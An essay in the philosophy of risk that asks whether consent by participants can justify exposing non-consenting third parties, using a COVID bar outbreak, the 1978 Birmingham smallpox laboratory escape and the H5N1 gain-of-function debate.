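# Whether consent to a risk can justify exposing people who did not consent

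## What consent to a risk does, and for whom

A person who consents to a risk agrees to let someone else raise her chance of suffering harm. Surgeons, boxing promoters, ski schools and the people who run drug trials all rely on such consent. People also use it to defend dangerous activities in general, arguing that nobody has grounds to object because the people in danger knew about the danger and accepted it. This defence is harder to assess when the activity also endangers people who did not consent.

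A simple example shows most of the difficulty. During an epidemic, some people meet in a bar. They all know that the virus is about and roughly how bad it can be, and they have decided that an evening out is worth the risk. Afterwards they go home, one to a partner, another to flatmates, and a third to a grandmother, who was never asked whether she accepted the risk.

*Chance, consent, and COVID-19*, a philosophical chapter on lockdowns by Ryan Doody, uses a bar as its running example. The Australian state of Victoria spent 262 days in lockdown over eighteen months, and Doody examines one defence of such measures. It holds that nobody has a right to expose others to a significant risk of grievous harm, so a government that closes the bars takes away no right that anyone had. Doody considers the objection that drinkers who know the danger and come anyway have given up their right not to be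 exposed to it, and that if everyone in the bar has done this, the state has no rights to protect there.

Doody thinks the objection fails because some of the people in the room have not really consented, and because the risk extends to people outside it. By gathering, the drinkers make it more likely that some of them will need a hospital bed. Health-care workers, and everyone else who depends on a working health service, bear part of that risk without having consented to it. Doody does not discuss families at home, but his reasoning applies at least as well to the grandmother, since the virus can reach her directly.

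Something close to the example happened in rural Illinois in February 2021, when a bar with room for about 100 people held an indoor opening event. In *Community Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Associated with a Local Bar Opening Event*, Sami, Turbyfill and colleagues (2021) linked 46 infections to it. Twenty-nine of the infected had been at the bar, three of them as staff. The other 17, more than a third of the known cases, had not been there but were contacts of people who had: twelve members of their households (five of them school-aged children), two student athletes, and three people in a long-term care facility where one guest worked as a nursing assistant. The only person hospitalized was a resident of that facility. A school closure kept 650 children at home. The count is probably low, because interviews were voluntary and only 37 of the 71 known contacts were tested. Without genome sequencing,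 the investigators could not confirm how the infections were related.

Third parties are people who face an activity's risk without taking part in the activity or agreeing to the exposure. Research ethicists call them bystanders.

### Consent as a waiver

If you validly consent to my doing something you have a right that I not do to you, you give up that right, and an act that would have wronged you no longer does. Philosophers call this a waiver. For example, a surgeon's incision that counts as treatment when the patient has agreed to it may be battery when she has not.

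The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry sets out the structure of consent: A consents to B's doing something to A, under a certain description of what B does. The person who agrees is also the person affected, which explains most of the limits on what consent can do. Someone who goes out for a beer can give up his own right not to be exposed to the risk, but not his grandmother's. A proxy can decide for a patient who lacks the capacity to decide for herself, but going out for a beer does not make someone a proxy for the rest of his household.

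A "yes" waives something only under certain conditions. The usual ones are capacity (the person is competent to decide), information (she knows enough about what she is agreeing to) and voluntariness. Each is open to dispute. Lawyers have used three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what the profession customarily mentions, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. Disclosure also does not guarantee understanding. Volunteers in drug trials tend to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the risks even after someone has explained both. Some philosophers therefore require less understanding. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person need only understand that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to.

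Doody applies the conditions to the bar with two invented characters. Missy is so misinformed about the virus that she does not realise an evening there is dangerous to her or anyone else. Essie knows the danger but is there because she works behind the bar and needs the wages. Missy's presence is therefore uninformed, while Essie's is voluntary in a sense, though much less so than her customers'. Doody concludes only that it is "not obvious" that either has waived her right, which seems to be about as much as the examples support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers roughly define coercion as threatening to make a person much worse off, if she refuses, than she is now or than she ought to be. Whether the prospect of losing a bar job fits that definition depends on what one thinks Essie is owed.

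Accepting a risk is also different from consenting to somebody's imposing it. If you leave your umbrella at home, you accept the risk of rain, but you haven't given anyone permission for anything. Doody takes a harder case from Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a tired commuter takes a short cut home through poorly lit warehouses where muggings sometimes happen, and a mugger attacks her. She took the risk knowingly, but she still has a complaint, unlike someone who loses in an honest lottery. Doody admits that the difference is hard to explain. He suggests that drinkers do consent to one another's risks, because each knowingly imposes a similar risk in return. This appeal to reciprocity leaves out anyone who stayed at home.

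Willingness also differs from consent, since a person who might have agreed to a risk has not necessarily done so. Saner (1982), in *Imposed Risk Controversies*, points out that even if a person would happily run some risk in exchange for a benefit, it does not follow that others may impose the risk on him whenever the benefit is available.

### Volenti and assumption of risk

The old common-law maxim *volenti non fit injuria* means that someone who consents suffers no wrong. As a defence to negligence, it lets a careless defendant escape liability altogether by showing that the injured claimant voluntarily agreed to take the risk, knowing its full nature and extent. American lawyers usually call this assumption of risk.

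In *Rethinking Risk-Taking* (2023), the legal scholar Jodi Gardner distinguishes consent in the strict sense, which authorises an act such as a touch that would otherwise be battery, from volenti, which concerns the risk of harm. In *Morris v Murray*, the English Court of Appeal held that a man who went flying with a drunken pilot had agreed to the risk of injury. Gardner observes that the man would hardly have said yes if the pilot had asked, "may I injure you by crashing the aircraft?"

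She wants the defence abolished. Many of the cases set an employee against an employer or a patient against a doctor, and people with few options accept more danger. An English judge wrote of one claimant in 1888 that "his poverty, not his will" had accepted the risk. Essie's problem is the same. British statutes already strike down contract terms that exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, yet volenti lets a defendant escape that liability because the claimant supposedly agreed to the risk. And judges have never made clear what would count as genuine agreement. In *Dann v Hamilton* a woman took a lift from a driver who she knew had been drinking, when she could have taken a bus for twopence. The judge doubted whether that made her a willing taker of the risk, or whether volenti applied at all.

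Gardner would have courts replace volenti by either finding that an element of negligence is missing or reducing the damages to reflect the claimant's own carelessness. She says few results would change. The defence rarely succeeds now, although defendants raised it in more than 70 reported cases in ten years.

Dorfman (2014), in *Assumption of Risk, After All*, defends the doctrine, arguing that critics have confused it with the harsh use that courts made of it against injured workers in the nineteenth century. He thinks it rests on a choice, which need not be an agreement with anybody. A person who knowingly walks into a danger that someone else has carelessly created becomes something like the owner of that risk, and cannot complain when it turns out badly. This view is more generous to defendants than Gardner would allow, and it fits badly with Thomson's example of the commuter, who also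 made a choice.

The dispute concerns the claims of people who took the risk themselves. On Dorfman's view, a person who chooses a risk comes to own the risk to herself, but not the risk to her neighbour. If the aircraft in *Morris v Murray* had crashed into a farmhouse, the passenger's willingness to fly would not have defeated the farmer's claim.

### Exposure that harms nobody

A risk imposition is an act that raises another person's chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. If the grandmother never catches the virus, she may still have a complaint, depending on whether a risk imposition needs justification in itself.

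Most philosophers who write about imposing risks on others think that doing so can infringe a right even when no harm results, and their standard example is Russian roulette. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) describes A spinning the cylinder of a revolver with one bullet in it, aiming at B's head and pulling the trigger. The chamber is empty, and B, who is asleep, is unhurt and never finds out. But no amount of fun for A could justify the act, a passer-by could rightly use force to stop it, and the state could rightly punish it. Smith takes these as signs that A has infringed a right of B's, which cannot be the right against being harmed, since A did not harm B.

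In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) gives the simplest account of the right. His Risk Thesis is that each of us has a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. McCarthy denies that rights are absolute. If I will die without a drug that you own, and you are away, I may take what I need, though I infringe your right and owe you compensation. Apart from cases such as self-defence, an infringement is permissible in two ways. Either the holder of the right consents, or the good the act does sufficiently outweighs the burden on her.

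To measure the burden of a risk McCarthy multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results:

burden = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

A 0.1 chance of a ten-unit harm is then as heavy a burden as a 0.01 chance of a hundred-unit harm, or the certainty of a one-unit harm. The heavier the burden, the greater the good needed to justify it. The pleasure of a drive in the country justifies the tiny risk to people who live by the road, but speeding requires a stronger reason, such as a critically injured passenger. No ordinary good justifies exposing someone to high levels of radiation. McCarthy adds that even when the good is sufficient, one ought to ask first unless asking would be unduly onerous, as it often is when the people at risk are unknown or very numerous. The drinker could easily ask his grandmother, who is upstairs.

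Doubts about a right not to be put at risk without consent start from small risks. Nearly everything people do puts somebody at some risk, so if every risk needed the consent of everyone exposed, almost no action would be allowed. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. McCarthy avoids it by letting ordinary goods outweigh small infringements of the right. Smith objects that this seems to make the right too weak. Making toast carries a minute chance, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills a neighbour. On McCarthy's view, the toast-maker infringes the neighbour's right, but wanting toast is enough to excuse the infringement. Doody has a related worry about compensation. McCarthy holds that infringing a right brings a duty to compensate, and it is hard to believe that people owe compensation for vanishingly small risks that came to nothing. Doody reports McCarthy's reply that in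 such cases one owes only a promise to make amends if the harm occurs.

An obvious repair is to limit the right to high risks. Saner, working on disputes over dams, reactors and laboratories, proposed that a court could stop an activity that exposed someone to a yearly risk of serious injury of about 1 in 100,000, would seek a compromise at about 1 in 1,000,000, and would not intervene at 1 in 10,000,000 or less. Any such threshold faces two objections. First, Smith imagines A picking his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which is loaded. With six chambers per gun, the risk to B is 1 in 600,000, which is below a plausible threshold, but the act seems hardly more acceptable than before. Second, a threshold favours spreading a risk over more people. Adapting a case of McCarthy's, Smith compares dumping a toxic chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harmful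 exposure, with dumping it in a river, which gives each of a million people a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If only the larger individual risk exceeds the threshold, the river is the better choice. Yet if the million risks are independent, the chance that at least one person downstream is harmed is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent.

Doody tentatively proposes a right to proper respect for oneself and one's projects, which both deliberate exposure and seriously risky exposure would breach. Smith thinks the problem is measuring risk by probability alone, and wants a second notion of risk based on what normally happens. Neither proposal has settled the dispute, but people disagree much less about serious dangers than about everyday risks such as those from making toast or using a gas stove. Anyone who exposes another person to a substantial chance of death owes a justification at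 the time, and a lucky outcome does not provide one afterwards.

### Three arguments from accepted risk

People who defend a dangerous activity by pointing to accepted risk may be making quite different arguments, all of which could come up on the drinker's doorstep.

He might tell his grandmother that everyone at the bar had chosen to be there. This is the argument from participants' consent:

- P1: Everyone who takes part in the activity has validly consented to its risk.
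- P2: If everyone who takes part in an activity has validly consented to its risk, running that risk wrongs no one.
- Conclusion: Running the risk wrongs no one.

P2 extends the argument to third parties, because "everyone who takes part" covers only the people in the bar, while "no one" covers the whole town.

Or he might say that he could fall ill just as she could, and would hardly have gone if he thought it reckless. This is the argument from shared exposure:

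- P1: The people who decide to run the risk would suffer the harm too.
- P2: Knowing this, they judge the risk worth running.
- P3: If people judge a risk worth running when they would suffer the harm too, they may expose others to it.
- Conclusion: They may expose others to this risk.

In this argument, third parties come in at P3, where the deciders' judgement about a danger to themselves becomes permission to endanger somebody else.

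Finally, he might remark that she runs as great a risk whenever she takes the bus, which is the argument from comparison:

- P1: People already accept risk X.
- P2: Risk Y is no larger than risk X.
- Conclusion: People should accept risk Y.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson lists a close relative of this argument, in which Y is smaller than X, as the "sheer size fallacy" in *Fallacies of Risk* (2004). Curry (2013) reproduces his premises and conclusion in a blog excerpt. The argument moves to third parties between P2 and the conclusion, but no premise states that step. The people who accepted X had their own reasons, and those who would bear Y may be different people, or the same people with no say this time. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson separates the size of a risk from its acceptability. If I endanger someone else to make my fortune, the risk may be exactly as large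 as if I endangered myself, but that does not make it equally acceptable.

A defender of exposing third parties to a risk can concede that they have not consented and offer another justification instead. This could be a benefit, reciprocity, compensation, collective authorisation (a public decision that binds even those who disagree), or hypothetical consent (the claim that third parties would agree if asked under suitable conditions).

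## Laboratory infections that reached people outside the laboratory

People who work with dangerous viruses are in some ways like the drinkers in the bar. They know about a danger, choose to go near it and go home afterwards. But their consent should be much better informed, because a laboratory can train its staff, write down its rules and keep out anyone who has not learned them. Laboratory work is therefore probably about the best case for the argument from participants' consent.

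### Birmingham, 1978

The last known natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and by the summer of 1978 the World Health Organization (WHO) was about to certify the world free of the disease. On 24 August, a Birmingham hospital admitted Janet Parker, a 40-year-old photographer in the anatomy department of the city's university medical school. That night Henry Bedson, who ran the smallpox laboratory on the floor below her studio, examined fluid from her blisters under an electron microscope and found a pox virus. Parker died on 11 September.

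*Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980), from a government inquiry, describes who had been near the virus and what precautions covered them. Two people worked with it at the bench: a research fellow who had been Bedson's doctoral student, and a technician with eleven years at the school. A trainee technician also had access. They had safety instructions in writing, and Bedson vaccinated them every year. He vaccinated the rest of his department every two years, along with the cleaners, porters and maintenance staff who came through it, and offered vaccination to the families of the department's staff. Everyone on the microbiology floor carried a card telling doctors that they worked close to dangerous organisms. Someone who is vaccinated against smallpox every year and carries such a card knows roughly what she is working with,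 although none of this is a signed acceptance of risk.

These precautions did not extend to the floor above, where Parker worked. She took no part in the smallpox work and, as far as the inquiry could tell, had never entered the laboratory. She was last vaccinated against smallpox in 1966, and the vaccine gives nearly complete protection for only about two years. In 1973, after smallpox from a London laboratory had killed two people, a university committee decided to offer vaccination to all departments of the medical school. The policy lapsed, and anatomy staff could not recall being offered the vaccine. Parker may well have known that the laboratory existed, since there were notices about it in the corridor below and she probably used a darkroom a few yards from its door. But the university did not treat her as someone at risk, so she had no occasion to accept or refuse the risk.

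It also gave her no card, and Shooter points out that her doctor had no way of knowing whether she worked near a smallpox laboratory. When she fell ill on 11 August, one family doctor prescribed an antibiotic, and his partner took the rash that followed for a drug reaction. On 21 August she moved to her parents' house. Her 70-year-old mother, Hilda Whitcomb, was vaccinated on 24 August, when the diagnosis came, but still developed smallpox on 7 September and later recovered. Bedson had taken his own life on 6 September. More than 300 people went into quarantine.

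The virus almost certainly came from the laboratory. A specialist in London could not distinguish the virus in either woman from a strain called Abid, which the laboratory had handled on 24 and 25 July. How it reached Parker is much less certain. Shooter thought the most likely route was a service duct that ran up to a room where Parker telephoned suppliers several times a day. She had placed an unusually large number of orders on 25 July. A visiting colleague from microbiology might instead have carried the virus to her on hands or clothes. Shooter also criticised the laboratory for handling live virus outside the safety cabinet and for letting staff walk between rooms in the same gowns and gloves.

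The university disputed much of this, but nobody claimed that Parker had chosen to work with smallpox. Magistrates dismissed the Health and Safety Executive's prosecution of the university without publishing their reasons, and a minister called the escape unexplained in a foreword to the report.

### Beijing, 2004

Less information is available about the second accident. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, writes in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024), using WHO figures, that the SARS virus escaped twice from a Beijing laboratory during the 2003–2004 epidemic, infecting nine people, one of whom died. He cites a 2004 *BMJ* report whose headline gives the WHO's view that breaches of safety regulations were the probable cause. Resnik presumes that the research involved no genetic manipulation. If he is right, studying the virus was dangerous even in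 its natural form.

Totals like these omit the facts that matter most for consent. Resnik does not say how many of the nine worked in the laboratory, whether the person who died was one of them, or what any of them knew beforehand. If all nine worked there, their infections would raise questions about training and pressure at work. If most were relatives and nurses, better training in the laboratory might have prevented their infections, but the laboratory workers could not have consented on their behalf.

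### Resnik's three groups

Resnik asks whether a laboratory distributes its risks fairly. One can judge either the outcome or the procedure that led to it. For example, when a state chooses a site for hazardous waste, people may ask whether the location is fair or whether the state chose it fairly. Resnik leaves outcomes aside for lack of space and considers procedure. To do this, he divides people into those who take part in work with dangerous agents, those who live near it, and the wider public.

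Resnik compares laboratory workers to firefighters. Firefighters face more danger at work than librarians, and this seems fair because firefighters have taken on the danger freely and knowingly. By the same reasoning, Resnik thinks it is procedurally fair for laboratory workers to run serious biological risks to which they have consented. He calls valid consent a key requirement for fairness, though not the only one. It also obliges senior investigators to tell students, postdoctoral fellows and technicians what the hazards are and what the laboratory does about them, including its protective equipment, decontamination, health monitoring and waste disposal.

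None of this applies to the other two groups. An escaped agent may endanger neighbours, and the danger can spread much further once the agent enters human, animal or plant populations. The people exposed may never have consented to the risk, and sometimes they could not have. For example, an accident at a laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed 66 people with anthrax in 1979, but the Soviet authorities covered it up, and confirmation took 15 years. For these people, Resnik looks to democratic decisions rather than extending the workers' consent to cover them.

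Parker does not fit neatly into any of his groups. She took no part in the research, but she was in danger because of where she worked, not where she lived. In Hansard (1978), a minister describes her to Parliament simply as a photographer in the anatomy department, with smallpox research going on in the same building. She had received none of the information that Resnik says workers must have, which counts against the argument that she gave implied consent (consent inferred from conduct) by keeping a job in a building with a smallpox laboratory. The same argument would also cover every student who used the tutorial rooms on the floor above hers. It seems better to count her as a neighbour who happened to have the same employer as the laboratory staff.

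The fact that Parker and the laboratory staff had the same employer counts against the university. McCarthy thought one ought to ask people before exposing them to a risk unless asking would be unduly onerous. The university knew who worked in the anatomy department and had already decided once to offer them vaccination. Informing Parker would have taken only a letter. She might still have refused, and then the university would have had to move her, move the laboratory or find some other justification for exposing her.

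### How good is the workers' own consent?

Resnik's account is only as strong as the consent workers actually give, and the Birmingham laboratory shows several ways that consent can be weak. The trainee had come straight from school, and nine months later she was allowed to work with smallpox virus. As far as Shooter could discover, the research fellow had never been formally trained in the special precautions for smallpox, and she told the inquiry that Bedson had never supervised her work with live virus since she began it in 1975. Both must have known that smallpox kills, but it is less clear that they knew which of their own daily habits were dangerous, and they needed to know that to judge the risk of the job.

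The two cleaners wiped the benches and mopped the floor of the outer room once a fortnight, usually on their own. The written rules confined open work with smallpox to an inner room, so a cleaner who trusted them would have thought the outer room fairly safe. Shooter concluded that the outer room could become heavily contaminated. Vaccination protected the cleaners, but if they agreed to the job because they relied on the rules, they consented to a smaller risk than the one they faced.

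Even well-informed people may find it hard to say no. Resnik observes that a trainee who disagrees with a supervisor about how much safety an experiment needs may damage both the relationship and her career. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, examine this kind of dependence among workers and consumers exposed to manufactured nanomaterials. They argue that the validity of consent depends partly on the relationship between the parties: how much one relies on the other, how close they are, and whether their interests coincide. A person can go along with others' expectations and still choose freely, provided she has both room to reflect and a real alternative.

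A junior member of Bedson's laboratory who wanted to object would have had few people to turn to. Bedson headed the department and was personally responsible for safety in the smallpox laboratory. He also chaired the university's committee on dangerous organisms and sat on the national advisory group that had recommended approving the laboratory. The department had two other safety officers, but their duties did not cover smallpox. Shooter regrets the conflict of responsibility this arrangement created for Bedson.

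Resnik worries about consent because organisations may move dangerous research to low-income countries, or to places with a poor record on human rights or worker safety, where someone might coerce, manipulate or deceive people into doing it. Nobody knows how often this happens. Poverty by itself is not coercion under the definition in the previous section, since offering a poor person a job does not threaten to make her worse off, but it does make the job harder to refuse, as it did for Essie behind the bar.

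Money also affects the danger. Laboratories have four biosafety levels, and at the highest the staff may work in sealed suits with their own air supply. Zoppè (2022), in *High-level biocontainment laboratories*, an opinion article, puts the running costs of such a laboratory at up to 10 million dollars a year. Resnik fears that countries unable or unwilling to pay for high containment may do risky work at a lower level. That would increase the danger to the staff and to people outside the laboratory, though only the staff would have consented to the risk.

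Spruit and colleagues argue that people can consent to unknown risks if they have an open conversation about how little anyone knows. Such risks seem to pose a deeper problem for consent, because people cannot be informed about what nobody knows, but Spruit and colleagues point out that medicine has always faced this problem. Drugs turn out to have unexpected side effects after they reach the market, and volunteers in drug trials face even more uncertainty.

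This is a good reply, but it assumes the experts recognise their own ignorance. WHO inspectors visited Birmingham in May 1978 and criticised the laboratory's facilities. In June Bedson wrote to the WHO that the risks "must be minimal", and one of the inspectors agreed that they probably were, though he still wanted the laboratory to meet the WHO's standard or stop the work. Shooter later wrote that he knew of no proven case of smallpox spreading through the air from laboratory cultures, and some experts doubted it could. If someone had told Parker that summer what the best-informed people believed, she would probably have heard that she had little to worry about.

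Still, many of the defects in laboratory workers' consent can be repaired. Shooter recommended proper instruction before anyone works with dangerous organisms, and supervision afterwards. From October 1978 recognised British trade unions could appoint safety representatives with a right to inspect the workplace, so a worried technician could talk to someone other than her professor. Resnik suggests that laboratories treat people who report their own mistakes more leniently, so that fear of punishment does not stop them from reporting accidents. If workers could also decline a particular experiment without losing their posts, their consent could be at least as good as a firefighter's. The defects are therefore a reason to reform laboratories rather than to give up Resnik's account of the workers. Reform might also have kept the virus away from Parker and her mother by making an escape less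 likely, but the university would still not have had their consent.

### From the worker to everyone else

The comparison with firefighters is less helpful when the danger is contagious, because burns do not spread from a firefighter to his family. A laboratory worker with smallpox may infect her children before anyone knows she is ill, and they may infect others. Spruit and colleagues describe consent as something between two parties, one who introduces a risk and one who bears it, but a contagious disease can keep spreading to people who never agreed to the risk.

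A little arithmetic shows how much of the danger the worker's consent can cover. Suppose that her chance of catching an infection at work in a given year is p, and that each such infection leads on average to n further infections among people who agreed to nothing. Then the expected numbers of infections are:

worker: p

other people: p × n

Her consent can therefore cover a share of 1/(1 + n). If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3, the worker expects 0.001 infections a year and everyone else expects 0.003 between them, so she can speak for a quarter of the total. Making the work safer lowers p, and with it the danger to everyone, but the share stays the same. To raise the share one has to reduce n, for example by isolating cases quickly. Resnik suggests antibody tests, where appropriate, for laboratory workers who feel perfectly well, and these could help to break the chain. (Estimates of how often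 laboratory infections actually happen come in the next section.)

The formula assumes that the worker falls ill first, but in Birmingham the virus could have reached Parker without making a laboratory worker ill. The inquiry found no case of smallpox among the laboratory's staff, and the colleague who may have carried the virus to Parker was at little risk because of regular vaccinations. Vaccinating the staff was plainly right, but it weakened the argument from shared exposure. The people who handled smallpox were among the best protected in the building, while Parker had last been vaccinated twelve years earlier.

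Some of the people further along the chain could at least have a say. Bedson's offer of vaccination to his staff's families implied that the work might endanger them, and a husband who heard this could object, get vaccinated or ask his wife to find another job. That falls short of consent, and children cannot consent at all, but it is more than Parker had. Whitcomb had no such warning when she took in her sick daughter, three days before anyone knew what the illness was, so she cannot have accepted the risk of catching smallpox even in Dorfman's sense of knowingly walking into a danger.

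People outside a laboratory cannot be asked to consent to its risks, because nobody knows in advance who will be infected. In February 1966 another photographer, who worked in the studio where Parker later worked, fell ill with smallpox. He had never been vaccinated against it and said he had never entered the laboratory. Shooter thought he had probably caught it from there, though after twelve years it was impossible to be sure. The form of smallpox was mild and nobody died, but doctors mistook many of the early cases for chickenpox or influenza. By the time they recognised the disease in April, it had reached at least a fourth generation of cases, and it eventually infected 73 people.

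## Influenza experiments that could start a pandemic

The Birmingham outbreak ended after two cases because doctors had an effective smallpox vaccine and could isolate people who had been near the patients. A new strain of influenza would be much harder to stop. In 2011 the public learned that two research teams had altered a deadly bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. An accident with such a virus could endanger almost everyone alive. Supporters argued that the research would help protect these people from a natural pandemic, not that they had all consented to the risk.

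### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is an influenza virus that mostly infects birds. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could naturally become able to spread between people. Each team made a strain that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use because influenza behaves in them much as it does in people. Fouchier called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

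In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Selgelid (2016) describes what followed. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, first recommended that journals publish the papers without their detailed methods. It later approved publishing revised versions in full, and both appeared in 2012. Influenza researchers agreed to suspend such experiments from January 2012 to February 2013. Many critics feared that someone would use the papers to make a weapon, while others feared that the viruses would escape by accident. The risk of an accident raises the problem of consent more directly, because only the researchers and their funders would be imposing it.

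Biologists call such work "gain-of-function" research, but the term also covers much ordinary science. Think Global Health describes gain of function as a technique behind many medical advances that becomes dangerous when people apply it irresponsibly to highly virulent pathogens. The argument here concerns a much smaller group of experiments, those with potential pandemic pathogens. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) uses this term for pathogens that spread efficiently among people, cause severe disease, encounter little existing immunity and differ genetically from anything in circulation. Escaped anthrax can kill people nearby, as it did in Sverdlovsk, but it hardly ever passes from person to person. An airline passenger could carry an influenza virus with all four properties to another continent.

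Laboratory workers' consent covers almost none of this danger. If one laboratory infection in ten starts a pandemic, and a pandemic infects a billion people, each laboratory infection leads on average to 100 million others, and the worker's consent covers about one hundred-millionth of the total infections. Fouchier's laboratory vaccinated its workers against H5N1, which was sensible but left them better protected than the public, as Bedson's staff had been.

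### How likely is an outbreak?

Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, both epidemiologists, began with the safety record of American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level. They took a rate of two laboratory infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, which they considered conservative, and imagined a moderate research programme of ten laboratories working for ten years. That makes 100 laboratory-years. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one infection is

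1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 0.18

or about 18 per cent, which Lipsitch and Galvani give as "nearly 20%".

Most infections would probably go no further. Lipsitch and Galvani cite an estimate that a laboratory-acquired influenza infection has at least a 10 per cent chance of spreading extensively. The chance of an outbreak in any one laboratory-year is then 0.002 × 0.1, or 0.0002, and over the whole programme it is

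1 − (1 − 0.0002)^100 ≈ 0.02

or about 2 per cent. They also report simple models in which an accidental infection has between a 5 and a 60 per cent chance of causing an outbreak. With those figures, the chance of an outbreak over the ten years is between about 1 and 11 per cent.

These numbers could be too high or too low. Health authorities might contain an outbreak before it becomes a pandemic. The infection rate is an average for American laboratories, and an unusually careful one should do better. But the calculation leaves out deliberate release and laboratories that might copy the published work in countries with weaker rules.

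Later in 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby added deaths to the estimate. In a summary by Daniel Rozell that Selgelid quotes, they put the chance of causing a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year, and the deaths from one at 2 million to 1.4 billion. The summary gives the expected toll as 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Multiplying the two lowest figures gives 200, so the lower end of that range seems to use the higher probability. Using different data, they put the chance at 0.05 to 0.6 per cent per worker-year. Oddly, this is higher than the estimate for a whole laboratory, which usually has several workers, and that suggests the result depends heavily on the choice of accident records.

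Fouchier started from the same data and concluded that his own research would cause a pandemic about once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is one pandemic per 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, so the estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. They disagree mainly about whether an average laboratory is a fair guide to Fouchier's. He argued that his special precautions made accidents there far less likely than the general record implies. Some defenders said that his laboratory, officially an enhanced level 3, was in effect as safe as level 4. Anthony Fauci, then head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, judged that the scientists had worked under the safest conditions.

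Precautions surely reduce the risk below the average. But nobody can check a rate of one in 33 billion years against experience, so the figure is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure of Fouchier's estimate and gives a 1 per cent chance to Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year. She should then put the risk at about 1 in a million per laboratory-year, nearly all of it from the small chance that Fouchier is wrong. Selgelid adds that even if Fouchier is right about his own laboratory, others may do similar work in less safe conditions.

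Spread over about seven billion people, 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year give each person a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying, and 2,000 expected deaths give each a 1 in 3.5 million chance. The higher risk is 20 times the yearly risk at which Saner would have let a court stop an activity, while the lower one falls in the range where the court might look for a compromise. The risk on Fouchier's estimate is too low for the court to consider. The estimates available in 2014 therefore differed too much for a limit on individual risk to settle whether the experiments were acceptable.

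### Extending the Nuremberg Code to the public

In 1947 the American judges who had tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners listed ten conditions for research on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first is the subject's voluntary consent. Others apply even when the subject has consented. The risk must not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and the experiment must be expected to yield results for the good of society that no other method could provide.

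Lipsitch and Galvani think the principles behind these limits apply a fortiori, or with even greater force, to research that endangers the public. Lipsitch developed the argument with the bioethicist Nicholas Evans and the philosopher Meira Levinson. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015), in *The Ethics of Biosafety Considerations in Gain-of-Function Research*, propose a framework for judging experiments that create dangerous new strains of influenza. The argument runs roughly as follows:

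- P1: Even when the subjects consent, an experiment that endangers human life is acceptable only if its benefits are important enough to justify the risk and safer methods could not provide them.
- P2: If the people in danger have not consented, the experiment needs at least as much justification.
- Conclusion: An experiment that endangers people who have not consented must meet both of the conditions in P1.

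P2 is hard to deny. Researchers may not expose a volunteer to serious danger for a trivial purpose, even though she has decided that the study is worth the danger and can leave it. It would be strange if they owed less to a stranger who had no chance to refuse.

The conclusion sets only a minimum, so an experiment might meet both conditions and still be wrong. Anyone who argues that benefit can replace consent therefore needs the further premise that a large enough benefit makes consent unnecessary. McCarthy accepts something like this, since he thinks a sufficient good can justify infringing a right. But the Nuremberg Code rejects it for human subjects, since it requires a doctor to get consent before testing even a very promising drug on anyone.

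Critics can object that the judges wrote the Code for research on human subjects, and that the only subjects in Fouchier's study were ferrets. Selgelid reports that Evans and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the reasons behind the Code's conditions on benefit apply to dangerous research in general. If so, one might ask why the Code's condition of consent should not apply too. If it did, nobody could do the experiments, and an equally strict rule for other activities would bring back the paralysis problem.

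Selgelid considers individual consent to such experiments "obviously infeasible", and suggests that community consent might serve instead. But being unable to ask everyone does not explain why a researcher may go ahead without asking. The two conditions on benefit must therefore provide more of the protection here than in a clinical trial, where consent already protects the subject.

### Whether safer research could provide the benefits

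Whether an experiment has a safer alternative depends on its aim. In 2013 the US health department adopted rules that allowed funding for work on transmissible H5N1 only if no safer method could answer "the same scientific question". One such question is whether H5N1 can evolve to spread through the air between mammals. Arturo Casadevall and colleagues, who defended the experiments, argued that making a virus that spreads this way was the only means of showing with certainty that it can. But if the aim is to reduce deaths from influenza, the experiments must be compared with everything else that might do so.

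Lipsitch and Galvani prefer the broader test and think the ferret experiments fail it. They list safer approaches, such as computer models of viral proteins, laboratory tests on single proteins, comparisons of existing strains, and work on vaccines that would protect against many kinds of influenza. Several of these are cheaper, so the same money would pay for studying more variants. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, Evans (2018) similarly criticizes the health department's later funding rules for not accounting for how different experiments can promote the same values. This seems right when the justification is public health, because people who bear a risk for the sake of better vaccines have little reason to care which scientific question led to them.

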